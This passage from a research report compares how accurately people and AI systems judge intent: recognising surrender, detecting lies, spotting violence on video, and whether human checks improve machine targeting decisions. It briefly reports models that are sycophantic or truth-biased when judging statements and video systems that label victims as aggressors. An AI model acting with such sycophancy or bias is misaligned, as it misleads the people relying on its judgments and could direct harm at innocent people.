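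So this part of Sparrow's difficulty applies to people too. A person may be better than a machine at understanding an improvised signal, such as a shirt tied to a stick, but only if they see it and share some idea of its meaning with the person making it.

### When the surrender might be a trick

Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a form of perfidy, the abuse of an enemy's trust in the laws of war. Sparrow argues that telling real surrender from fake is much harder than recognizing the signal. A man with a grenade under his coat can raise his hands as convincingly as a man without one, and the evidence on lies and hidden weapons suggests that people, too, would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

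Jasutis and colleagues give a training exercise in which surrender is hard to recognise. Forty soldiers lay down their weapons 200 metres away and walk towards your trench. At 50 metres, twenty of them start to run. They may be attacking or trying to escape fire from their own side. The suggested answer depends partly on whether anyone had told them to walk slowly. Under that answer, you may attack the runners if the context suggests a trick, but not any of the others who clearly still mean to surrender.

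Waiting for better evidence is dangerous. In an experiment reported in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011), police officers aimed at a suspect whose gun was pointing down and ordered him to drop it. The suspect then either surrendered or tried to shoot. When the suspect tried to shoot, the officers generally couldn't fire first. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a later study of police cadets, describes what appears to be the same experiment and gives the average times as 360 milliseconds for the suspect and 380 for the officer. The experiment didn't measure how well officers recognize surrender, but it explains why someone who fears a trick might not wait to see whether a surrender is real.

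One false surrender can therefore endanger many people who surrender honestly. In Iraq in 2003, fighters who pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes, according to a commentary published during the invasion. American soldiers then became much more likely to shoot Iraqis who didn't behave correctly while surrendering. In Sri Lanka in 2001, the head of the army said the Tamil Tigers often hid suicide bombers among surrendering fighters, and that few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners. He was explaining why his army had reported many enemy dead and hardly any captives, so he had a motive to exaggerate how often this happened.

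Doubt of this kind can also reinforce itself. Suppose 1,000 groups offer to surrender and ten of them are faking. Soldiers who treated every offer as a trick would be wrong 99% of the time. Now suppose the soldiers become known for shooting people who surrender, which deters nine in ten of the honest groups but none of the fakers. Of the 109 groups who still come forward, ten are faking, or about 9%. The soldiers' suspicion now looks better founded, although the number of fakers hasn't changed.

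Armies deal with this mainly through procedures that don't require soldiers to be good at reading faces. When Islamic State fighters in Mosul offered to surrender in 2017, Iraqi forces told them to come out in small groups. The fighters refused, and turned out to be planning a mass suicide attack. The instruction tested their intent, as a warning does at a checkpoint. When people do come forward, soldiers keep their weapons aimed at them, restrain them and search them.

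### Recognized but not accepted

Soldiers can recognize that someone is trying to surrender and still kill them, so a death alone doesn't show that they misread the attempt. In 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq attacked a truck carrying two insurgents, then radioed that the men had got out "wanting to surrender". Headquarters passed on a military lawyer's advice that people can't surrender to an aircraft and that the men were still valid targets. The crew attacked again and eventually killed both men. The incident became public in 2010, when WikiLeaks released US military logs.

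By their own account, the crew recognized the surrender. Their mistake was in deciding whether to accept it. Adam Roberts, a scholar of the laws of war, called the lawyer's advice "dogmatic and wrong", because people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they do so clearly enough. Different legal advice might have saved the two men, but more accurate observation would not have.

That advice reflects a legal disagreement. The US military's law of war manual says that a surrender protects someone only if it is feasible for the other side to accept it, meaning that they can practically and safely take him into custody. Its example is the crew of an anti-aircraft gun who fire at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second pilot can't land and take prisoners. Jasutis and colleagues reply that Article 41 of the protocol contains no such condition,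 so anyone who clearly surrenders is protected from that moment. On their view, the attacker must stop attacking whether or not he can take prisoners. Under the American rule, a pilot and a foot soldier may have different duties even if they recognize the same gesture equally well.

Many killings have nothing to do with feasibility, because someone who shoots a prisoner knows that he has surrendered. In February 2025 the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine said they had recorded 79 executions of captured Ukrainian soldiers, in 24 incidents, since the end of August 2024. Many of the victims had surrendered or were already in Russian custody when Russian soldiers shot them. A UN report in March 2023 documented killings of prisoners and incapacitated soldiers by both sides.

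Whether to count such killings in a human baseline depends on what the baseline is for. Sparrow offers three standards that a machine might have to meet:

- **The empirical standard** is how well soldiers actually perform in the field.
- **The reasonable expectation standard** is how well soldiers would perform if they made every reasonable effort to check.
- **Perfection** means coming close to never attacking anyone who has surrendered.

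The first includes soldiers who are careless or don't bother to look, so it reflects more than their ability to recognise surrender. Executions belong in the count when comparing how many surrendering soldiers would survive an encounter with people or with machines. But including them in a comparison of how well each reads the signal would make people look much worse at it than they are.

### The nearest experiments

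Experiments with police come closest to a controlled test of whether people recognise surrender, but most shooting experiments test a different judgment. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that nine of them had participants decide whether a suspect was armed. That is not the same as deciding whether someone is surrendering, because in war a person may be armed and surrendering at the same time.

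*Oscillatory Neural Correlates of Police Firearms Decision-Making in Virtual Reality* (Alexander, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) did test surrender. The study put 27 British firearms officers and 54 people with no police experience into a virtual courtyard. A man walked into view holding a handgun, a knife or a drinks can, and participants drew a pistol or a Taser or left both holstered. If the man had a weapon, he then attacked half the time and raised both hands the other half. Participants had to shoot if he attacked and press a safety button if he surrendered.

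Everyone responded much more slowly to surrender than to attack. The officers shot attackers faster than novices of the same age did, but the groups' response times did not differ significantly when attacks and surrenders were combined. Some of the delay may come from the task, since participants who were already aiming only had to squeeze a trigger to shoot. The movements may also have looked alike at first, because the man with the handgun began his attack by raising a hand too. Alexander and colleagues report response times but not how often people shot a man who was surrendering, so their results can't be used to calculate an error rate.

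Fear seems to produce that mistake. Scientific American's *Stress Training for Cops' Brains Could Reduce Suspect Shootings* describes experiments in Amsterdam in which more anxious officers fired more often at suspects who had surrendered. *The Anxiety Bias*, a blog summary of what appears to be the same research, adds that anxious officers looked at much the same things as calm ones and still responded well to real threats. The researchers concluded that anxiety had biased the officers towards shooting, which in signal detection terms is a lower threshold. But if officers shot the same share of real attackers and more of the people who were surrendering, their d′ fell as well, unless they were already shooting nearly every attacker and had no room to improve.

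*Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* reports a training exercise in which 24 trainees each faced three role players at close quarters. All 24 shot the armed attacker, six shot an unarmed man who behaved aggressively, and two shot an unarmed man who was passive. The unarmed men had instructions to obey any command, but they weren't surrendering, so the results are only a rough guide to how reliably people recognise surrender. With so few trainees, the result for the passive man is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%.

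### Surrendering to a camera

People can sometimes recognise surrender from a distance, even with only video to go on. In 1991 an American Pioneer drone flew low over Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, to assess damage from a naval bombardment. Several Iraqi soldiers signalled to the unarmed aircraft that they wanted to surrender. The people watching the video understood, and ground troops later landed and took the soldiers prisoner.

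Ukraine has turned this into a procedure. According to Jasutis and colleagues, a Russian soldier who wants to surrender first contacts a hotline and receives a time and place. He waits there for a drone, makes sure its operator can see him and raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood, then guides the soldier slowly to Ukrainian troops. If the soldier loses sight of the drone, he waits for another one. By early January 2023 the project's spokesman had reported more than 4,000 requests to surrender, which is not a count of completed surrenders. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots that people controlled remotely.

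The Ukrainian procedure works around most of the difficulties Sparrow describes. Both sides agree on the signal beforehand, the operator expects it, and the soldier can tell that the operator has seen it. A soldier who spontaneously raises his hands to a passing drone has none of these advantages. The operator may see him for only a few seconds, can't hear him shout and may have no way to tell him what to do. Successful surrenders are also more likely to become known than failed ones, because if an operator mistakes a surrendering man for a fighter and kills him, there may be no witness to report that he was surrendering.

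Air crews and gunners are in an even worse position to judge. A soldier clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream, but the pilot of a fast jet making repeated attacks can hardly tell whether the first pass left anyone unable to fight. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the law allows for this by judging people on the information reasonably available to them. The human baseline would therefore be much lower for a machine that replaces a jet pilot than for one that replaces an infantryman.

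Nobody can reliably estimate either baseline. For an observer at close range with a clear view, the best available comparison is the video game in which police officers distinguished guns from harmless objects and shot about 4% of unarmed men. Raised hands are at least as easy to see as a mobile phone, so an error rate of a few per cent is a reasonable guess for calm people. Fear or a recent false surrender would raise that rate.

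Military records can't replace the guess with a measurement, for the same reasons that they can't show how often soldiers misread hostile intent. The easy cases alone could outnumber all the others. In 1971, for example, about 93,000 Pakistani soldiers surrendered to the Indian army.

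## How accurate are AI systems at the same judgments?

Researchers have tested how well AI systems detect lies far more thoroughly than how well they recognise attacks or surrender. Software trained on examples of lies does better than people who only read or listen to a statement, but language models that are just asked for a verdict do about as badly as people. In video, AI systems are very good at spotting visible weapons and violence but much worse at working out who is attacking whom. Nobody seems to have published a study measuring how well they recognise surrender.

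### Software trained on lies

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports from 25 years of research on software that detects lies from words alone. In a typical study, researchers collect statements labelled as true or false, convert the text into numbers such as word counts, train a model on most of the statements and test it on the rest. Across 3,653 such models, the average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), adjusted to a test in which half of the statements are lies. If the mistakes fall equally on lies and truths, this accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, compared with about 0.20 for people who judge passively.

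However, the machines and the people judged different material, and some of the machines' material was probably easier. About 42% of the reports concerned fake reviews. A quarter of all the reports used the same collection of genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones by workers paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A model can do well on that collection by picking up differences between the two groups of writers that are unrelated to lying.

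Loconte and colleagues estimate that AI systems are 62% accurate in offline experiments, which are closest to the studies of people, and about 81% accurate in online ones. The 62% is a rough estimate (the interval is 45% to 76%), and accuracy may be higher in online studies partly because they supply more training data. Still, AI's lead over people on laboratory lies could be closer to 8 percentage points than 20.

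Unreliable truth-or-lie labels also affect the scores. Only 12.46% of the reports used fully verifiable statements, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't verify what they wrote. About a quarter used labels inferred from sources such as a court's decision or raters' opinions. A model trained on raters' opinions learns to imitate human lie detection, including its mistakes.

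Accuracy also falls when a model is tested on new material. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a different dataset from the one used for training, and doing so lowered estimated accuracy by 4.7 points. In some studies accuracy fell to chance. For example, software trained to detect false opinions failed to detect false statements about intentions, which are closer to what a border guard needs to detect. Models also made poor use of base rates. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, average accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% they would have reached by always giving the more common answer.

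Loconte and colleagues propose that lie detection from words has an accuracy ceiling of 70–75%. They argue mainly that unrelated methods reach about the same accuracy. Trained coders who score transcripts reach about 70%, interviews that make lying harder reach 71%, and software reaches 74%. Replacing simple features of the text with more sophisticated representations of its meaning added only 1.5 points.

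The plateau seems real, but "ceiling" is too strong. The 74.4% figure is an average, and an AI system reached 87% on the deception dataset discussed in *Beyond AI advice*. Overfitting may also have inflated the figures for manual methods, so some of the agreement may be coincidence. Still, the evidence suggests that better algorithms have not helped much, as we would expect if the words contain few valid cues.

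The review is weak evidence of how well the strongest AI systems of late 2026 would do, because it covers research only up to the end of 2025 and only 12 of its reports used large language models, such as GPT-4.5, FLAN-T5 and Llama-2. These did 1.2 points worse than conventional statistical models, but researchers had mostly prompted them without training them on lies. Smaller language models, which researchers usually train for the task, did 3.5 points better than the conventional models.

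### Asking a language model for a verdict

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether language models detect lies better when they can consult research on deception. They gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements were hotel reviews, court testimony, opinions about friends, and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each prompt summarized one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the model also received six relevant passages from the theory's main publications.

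The passages made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The scores for truths and lies were close to those of the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies. The d′ values in the table follow from the two accuracy columns.

| Judge | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Statements called true | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 47% | 57% | 0.20 |
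| Models without passages | 62.1% | 43.8% | 59.7% | 0.15 |
| Models with passages | 59.7% | 47.0% | 57.0% | 0.17 |
| Models using truth-default theory | 88.7% | 12.8% | 88.1% | 0.08 |
| Models using the verifiability approach | 39.4% | 78.3% | 32.2% | 0.51 |

Even 54.6% overstates the models' accuracy, because 416 of the 700 statements were true. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the models would have averaged about 53%. Calling every statement true would have scored 59.4%, more than the models averaged under any of the seven theories.

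Changing the theory in the prompt mostly changed how readily the models called a statement a lie. Models using truth-default theory called only 12% of the statements lies. Models using the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, called 68% of them lies. An agency that switched its prompt from the first theory to the second could therefore accuse more than five times as many people.

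Sensitivity improved somewhat, to a d′ of about 0.5, when models used either the verifiability approach or a theory that honest people give more details and complications. But both worked best on the hotel reviews, which come from the collection with two different groups of writers. Without the extra passages, models using the details theory scored 71% on the reviews and 52% on opinions about friends. No people judged these 700 statements, so the match with human scores comes from comparing different studies.

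Some earlier models were much more trusting. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people called 59–64% of messages true and were 50–53% accurate, while models called 67–99% true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), which analyzed 4,800 judgments by eight models, found less truth bias in models trained to reason step by step, but still more than in people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did well on truths and badly on lies. The paper interprets this as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people, though ordinary truth bias would produce the same pattern.

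A model can also judge far too many statements to be lies. In one of Markowitz and Levine's 2025 experiments, according to MSUToday (2025), a model judged 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths. A typical human judge calls fewer statements lies, but the model's d′ of 0.21 is almost the same as the human figure.

Video doesn't seem to help language models much either. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 66%, 57% and 54% on three sets of videos without any training on them. The best existing systems built for the task scored 68%, 60% and 58%. The paper's new system did better than all of these.

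Markowitz and Levine cite a result that looks considerably stronger, from Miah and colleagues (2025), who reached nearly 80% accuracy with language models on material from real trials. But labels for trial testimony tend to depend on what the court decided, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with courts. On the same collection of trials, Markowitz and Levine's models scored around 60% under most theories.

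No one seems to have published tests of how well the strongest late-2026 models detect human lies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models in the 2026 experiment, but it was also the most inclined to call statements true, which raises accuracy when most statements are true. Its result therefore may not mean that newer models do better.

### Liars can use language models too

People may know more about how lies sound than they show when they judge whether someone is lying. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and Llama 3.3 to rewrite statements so that a lie-detection program would change its verdict. The program had correctly classified 78% of its test statements, and the researchers used only statements it had classified correctly and confidently. The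 people and the model had up to ten attempts at each statement and saw the program's verdict after each one.

People made true statements look like lies 52% of the time, while Llama did so only 4% of the time. Llama made lies look true 91% of the time, compared with 53% for people. An analysis of the wording suggests that people deliberately changed cues to deception, while the model made general changes that the program associated with truth.

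This experiment measured rewriting, so it doesn't show that either people or Llama would be good at spotting lies. The human result fits Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that people use roughly the right cues, although the feedback may also have taught participants what the program responded to. The Llama result is a problem for anyone who wants to screen written statements, because a liar with a language model might beat the software. However, the liar usually wouldn't get ten attempts and a running score.

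### Weapons and violence in plain view

Most software for finding threats on video recognises objects or actions and doesn't infer intent. The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90.2% of the weapons in 2,191 new images, and 94.3% of its detections were correct. It can't determine what a person holding a weapon intends to do with it. Nobody tested people on these images. The closest human result comes from the shooting game, where police officers correctly classified about 96% of men as armed or unarmed under severe time pressure.

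The 94.3% is a positive predictive value, so it depends on how common weapons were in the test images, about 80% of which contained one. If no image contained more than one weapon and the false detections were spread evenly over the images, the detector would raise a false alarm on about 4% of images. At that rate, if only one image in 1,000 showed a weapon, about 2% of the detector's alarms would be real. The full surveillance system raises an alarm only after detecting a weapon in several video frames, which should increase that share.

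Violent actions are also fairly easy for machines to recognise. Benoit, Bresson and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time vision-based violent actions detection through CCTV cameras with pose estimation*, report 92% accuracy for a system that tracks the position and speed of people's limbs. Language models can recognise violent actions without special training. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, asked several systems to judge whether a security operator would need to look at each of 799 clips, mostly from films and online videos. The best systems scored about 0.97 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violent clips found with the share of flagged clips that were violent.

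Two people each judged a sample of the same clips. Leaving out clips they were unsure about, one agreed with the official labels on 95 of 97 and the other on 48 of 48. People and machines both came close to a perfect score, so the test can't show which is better. The difficult clips are more informative. Both people were unsure about a clip of threatening stares, and they disagreed about one in which motorcyclists close in on a car. In both clips, the viewer has to judge what somebody is about to do.

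Some systems have explicit instructions not to flag such cases. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to flag a "clearly visible act" of deviant, abnormal or criminal behaviour.

AI systems do much worse when they have to work out who is attacking whom. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,004 multiple-choice questions about 2,683 short clips, most of them violent. Some questions were about one fact, such as who the aggressor was, and others were about who did what to whom. Each had between four and eight possible answers, so guessing would score at most 25%. The best of 17 model configurations scored 47%, and GPT 5.1 scored 41%. Thirty-four people answered five questions each from the same pool and got 83.5% right. With only 170 answers, the human figure could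 easily be off by five or six points, but the gap between people and the best model is more than 36 points.

The models erred towards seeing aggression. On average, they labelled 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as aggressors. In a separate test of four of the stronger models, most recognised at least 78% of the aggressive clips but no more than about 60% of the harmless ones. A security system with this bias could send officers after the victim.

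Telling the models to work out each person's role and the direction of the attack raised the best score to 51%. Most of the models were small, and GPT 5.1 is no longer among the strongest, so the gap may have narrowed. These questions don't test intent, because a model could identify the man who threw the punch without knowing whether he was defending himself. But a system that confuses attacker and victim is unlikely to judge either person's purpose correctly.

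### Before the first blow

Penchala, Mujawar and colleagues (2026) ran the machine test closest to the street-camera experiments. In *Can We Anticipate Violence?*, they trained a system to analyze faces, sound and body movement in clips that stop before any violence begins. On 91 new clips, it recognised 59 of the 62 risky ones and 24 of the 29 normal ones, an accuracy of 91.2%. The people who watched street-camera footage in Troscianko's experiment scored about 70%, so the system appears to be far more accurate.

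The two tests have different kinds of ground truth, though. Troscianko's observers had to tell scenes that led to a crime from closely matched harmless ones. Penchala and colleagues had each clip graded by how risky the behaviour looked, so their system learned to match human ratings of danger. The highest grade included people handling weapons or getting ready to strike. Many of the source videos are films, and film-makers often signal coming violence on purpose. Penchala and colleagues say they were not trying to infer intent, and they didn't test people on the clips.

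The system also wrongly flagged 5 of the 29 normal clips, or 17%. If 1% of clips led to violence, only about 5% of its alarms would be real. Continuous video might be harder still. Penchala and colleagues describe an earlier system that could recognise the moments before a fight in trimmed clips, but on continuous video it often confused those moments with normal activity or with the fight itself.

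The clearest machine success at judging intention itself is still Cavallo and colleagues' classifier for reaches towards a bottle. It beat people by a wide margin with the help of motion-capture measurements.

### Surrender

Arguments about autonomous weapons often depend on whether a machine could recognise surrender, but there seems to be no published figure for how accurately any machine does so. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and people who are hors de combat among the things AI could learn to recognise, and rates these problems as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its example is software that finds Red Cross markings on a military hospital's tents and trucks. These markings are fixed symbols, which are much easier to recognise than a frightened soldier's behaviour.

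*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) goes further and proposes that autonomous weapons identify surrendering, wounded and unarmed people in ordinary and infrared images, for example from drones. The weapon would have to distinguish them from soldiers lying in ambush, who may look much like the wounded from above, so this task would require something close to a judgment of intent.

The closest measured result concerns gestures used to command drones. *UAV-GESTURE* (2018) reports that software recognised 13 such gestures with 91.9% accuracy, using 119 outdoor video clips. The gestures came from standard signals for handling aircraft, so each had a known form and meaning. In that respect they resemble Ukraine's arranged surrenders more than a soldier suddenly putting his hands up. Jasutis and colleagues point out that the law gives no comprehensive guidance on which signals show an intention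 to surrender, so anyone training software to recognise surrender would first have to decide which signals to include.

Some models know the usual conventions but can apply them too readily. *MUCAR* (2025), a test of ambiguous phrases paired with pictures, includes a phrase that can mean either giving up or literally lifting a white flag. One model correctly linked a white flag in a paintball game with surrender. Another gave the same answer for a person holding up a white flag in an open field, where the literal meaning was correct. Soldiers can make this mistake too, and two answers don't show how often models get such cases right.

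Even perfect recognition of raised hands would identify only an action and leave open whether the surrender was sincere.

### The figures side by side

The table shows the best available human figure for each task. People and machines judged the same material in only a few cases. Among these, a machine was far better at detecting one set of lies, and people were far better at working out who had attacked whom.

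| Task | Best human figure | Machine figure | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting lies in general | 54% for passive judges, about 70% for trained interviewers | 74% for trained software, about 53% for prompted language models | No, mostly different statements |
| Detecting lies in one shared dataset | 51% | 87% | Yes, for that kind of lie |
| Seeing a weapon in plain view | About 96% correct | 90% of weapons found, 94% of detections correct | No, different images and scoring |
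| Recognising visible violence | Agreed with the labels on 48 of 48 clips | F1 of 0.97 | Partly, but the clips were too easy |
| Identifying who attacked whom | 83.5% | 47%, or 51% with extra instructions | Yes, though only 34 people took part |
| Predicting violence | 72% | 91% | No, different clips and ground truth |
| Reading the intention behind a reach | 68% on the easiest reaches | 92% | Partly, but the machine had better measurements |
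| Recognising surrender | No figure | No figure | No |

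## Does a human check improve a machine's judgment?

A human check can make a machine's judgment better or worse, and in the main experiments on lie detection, people made good software's judgments less accurate. Approving a machine's output is a different task from judging alone, so neither the person's accuracy nor the machine's predicts how well they will do together.

A person who checks a machine's judgments may see only the cases it flags. Suppose a weapon's software watches 10,000 people, of whom 100 are attackers. It flags 90 of the attackers and 5% of the harmless people, which is 495 of them. An operator who must approve each strike sees only these 585 people. About 15% of them are attackers, compared with 1% of the crowd, and he never sees the ten attackers the software missed. If he approves strikes on 70% of the attackers he sees and 30% of the harmless people he sees, he cuts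 the number of harmless people attacked from 495 to about 149 but lets 27 more attackers go. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

The operator also knows that the software has flagged each of these people as an attacker. He may agree without looking properly, or he may distrust the software and reject correct warnings, and experiments have found both errors.

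### Overruling a good lie detector

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, trained software on true and invented statements about people's plans for the coming week. They then asked 586 people to rate some of the statements on a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". The slider started in the middle for one group and at the software's verdict for the other two. Of those two, one could move it anywhere and the other only 10 points either way. The d′ values are calculated from the two columns before them.

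| Judge | Lies caught | Truths accepted | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 76% | 60% | 0.96 | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 0.07 | 50% |
| People free to overrule the software | 25% | 76% | 0.03 | 51% |
| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 74% | 0.90 | 67% |

Truth bias, the explanation Kleinberg and Verschuere give, can't fully account for this result. A general tendency to believe people would move the threshold but leave d′ at 0.96, and d′ fell almost to zero. People seem to have ignored the software's information. Those who could overrule it agreed with its verdicts on 46.8% of the statements, about the same as the 47.1% for people who had never seen its verdicts. The 10-point limit preserved most of the software's accuracy because it stopped people from reversing most of its verdicts.

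Sending people only the cases that are difficult for the machine, a common suggestion, didn't help either. On the 180 statements where the software's confidence was lowest, it was right 62% of the time alone. When people could overrule it, the final judgments were right 55% of the time, though a gap that size could be chance.

The researchers had hoped that people would catch mistakes the software couldn't, such as a traveller's plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. But every statement described a different plan, and the judges may not have known enough about most of them, so the experiment is a rather harsh test of the idea that people contribute context.

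Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested whether people overrule a machine less when they know how accurate it is. Each of the 373 participants judged ten statements about events such as operations and car accidents. A fictitious lie detector gave a verdict on each statement, at one of five levels of confidence. The researchers told some participants that it was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate, and made its verdicts right about that often.

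On a 100-point scale, participants moved "lie" verdicts an average of 19 points towards truth, but moved "truth" verdicts only 5 points towards lying. They adjusted the most confident "lie" verdicts the most. With the better detector, accuracy measured by AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.90 for the machine alone to 0.76 with people involved. If the ratings follow bell curves, d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.0. With the poor detector, the AUC was 0.54 for the machine alone and 0.57 with people involved, which was not a significant difference.

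Resisting a confident accusation is less foolish than the paper's title suggests. A verdict near the end of the scale leaves more room to move back towards the middle, so the measure itself produces some of the effect. The researchers also assigned confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one. Participants would still have done better by copying the detector, which was 89% accurate. Even those who knew its accuracy rated their own ability slightly above the machine's on average, and people who rated themselves more highly departed further from its verdicts.

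### Asking for a verdict and obeying it

People may behave very differently when they have chosen to consult the machine. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each judged one statement about somebody's weekend plans. They knew that half of the statements were lies. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) points out that they did not know the software was 67% accurate.

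Without the software, people accused 19% of authors of lying. In a group where everyone saw the software's verdict, people accused 30% of authors overall, but only 40% of those the software had classified as liars. Another group could buy the verdict for five pence. About a third of its members did, and they accused 85% of the authors the software had classified as liars.

Since half of the statements were lies, the published accuracy and accusation rates imply roughly the following. (The row for buyers rests on only 160 people.)

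| Judge | Liars accused | Honest authors accused |
|---|---|---|
| People without the software | 16% | 23% |
| People shown its verdict | 37% | 24% |
| People who bought its verdict | 66% | 50% |
| Software alone | 81% | 47% |

Showing everyone the verdict helped people catch more than twice as many liars with hardly any more false accusations. But among people who chose to buy the verdict, false accusations more than doubled. These buyers don't seem to have been unusually suspicious. When the researchers withheld the verdict from people who had asked for it, those people accused 28% of authors, not significantly more than the 21% accused by people who hadn't asked. If an agency lets its officers decide when to consult a lie detector, the officers who consult it may therefore be the ones most likely to follow its verdict.

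People who trust a machine too much show automation bias when they follow its output despite contrary information they have or could find, and complacency when they assume it is working and stop checking. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, describes experiments in which people with a machine's help did better than people without it when the machine was right, but worse when it was wrong, even though they were free to ignore it. Pilots relied too much on systems such as engine-fire detectors even when they knew the systems could fail.

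Coco also reports that people over-trust a machine more as it becomes more reliable. This is a problem when a person is supposed to catch a good machine's rare mistakes, because they have usually seen a long run of correct outputs before the first wrong one.

People overrule lie detectors but defer to cockpit instruments, perhaps because judging a liar seems more subjective than reading an instrument. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which people conformed more to an AI on objective tasks, such as counting dots, and more to other people on subjective ones. Most people also think they can judge a liar, while few have their own opinion about an engine fire they can't see. Intent seems subjective, but an operator who sees it displayed as a red symbol on a screen might treat it like an instrument reading.

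### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado, killing its two airmen, and then a US Navy F-18. The Tornado is the clearer case of deference to the machine. The system classified it as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification.

Commanders responded by adding a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, explains how the second shootdown happened anyway. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*:

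1. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
2. The battalion's tactical director, who supervised several firing units, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare.
3. The units were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know that this would happen or didn't remember.
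4. Near the supposed target, the interceptor began searching with its own seeker. It found the F-18 and destroyed it.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight.

The director's check failed because he misunderstood what the machine would do next. He didn't knowingly approve a shot, and nobody in this sequence judged the F-18 pilot's intent, so someone much better at reading intentions could have given the same order. Hawley puts more blame on the Army, which had taught crews rote drills and encouraged them to trust the system without question. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

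The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles, so the check prevented further mistakes of this kind. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more came.

### The school in Minab

The role of AI in the deadliest recent case is still disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths.

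Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026) gives more of Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline overstates the findings, because AI was one cause among several and the Pentagon had not published the review.

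Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the review was nearly finished but would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

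If the press accounts are right, the strike involved a mistake about what the building was, not about anyone's intent. It is still relevant to human checks, because a reviewer who relies on the same outdated images as the machine will probably approve the same wrong target, however carefully he looks. To say that he relied too much on AI, we would need to know what other information he could have consulted and how long he had, and the public accounts don't settle either point.

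### Hundreds of other experiments

The lie-detection results fit a broader pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

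The result depended heavily on who was better to start with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
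| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

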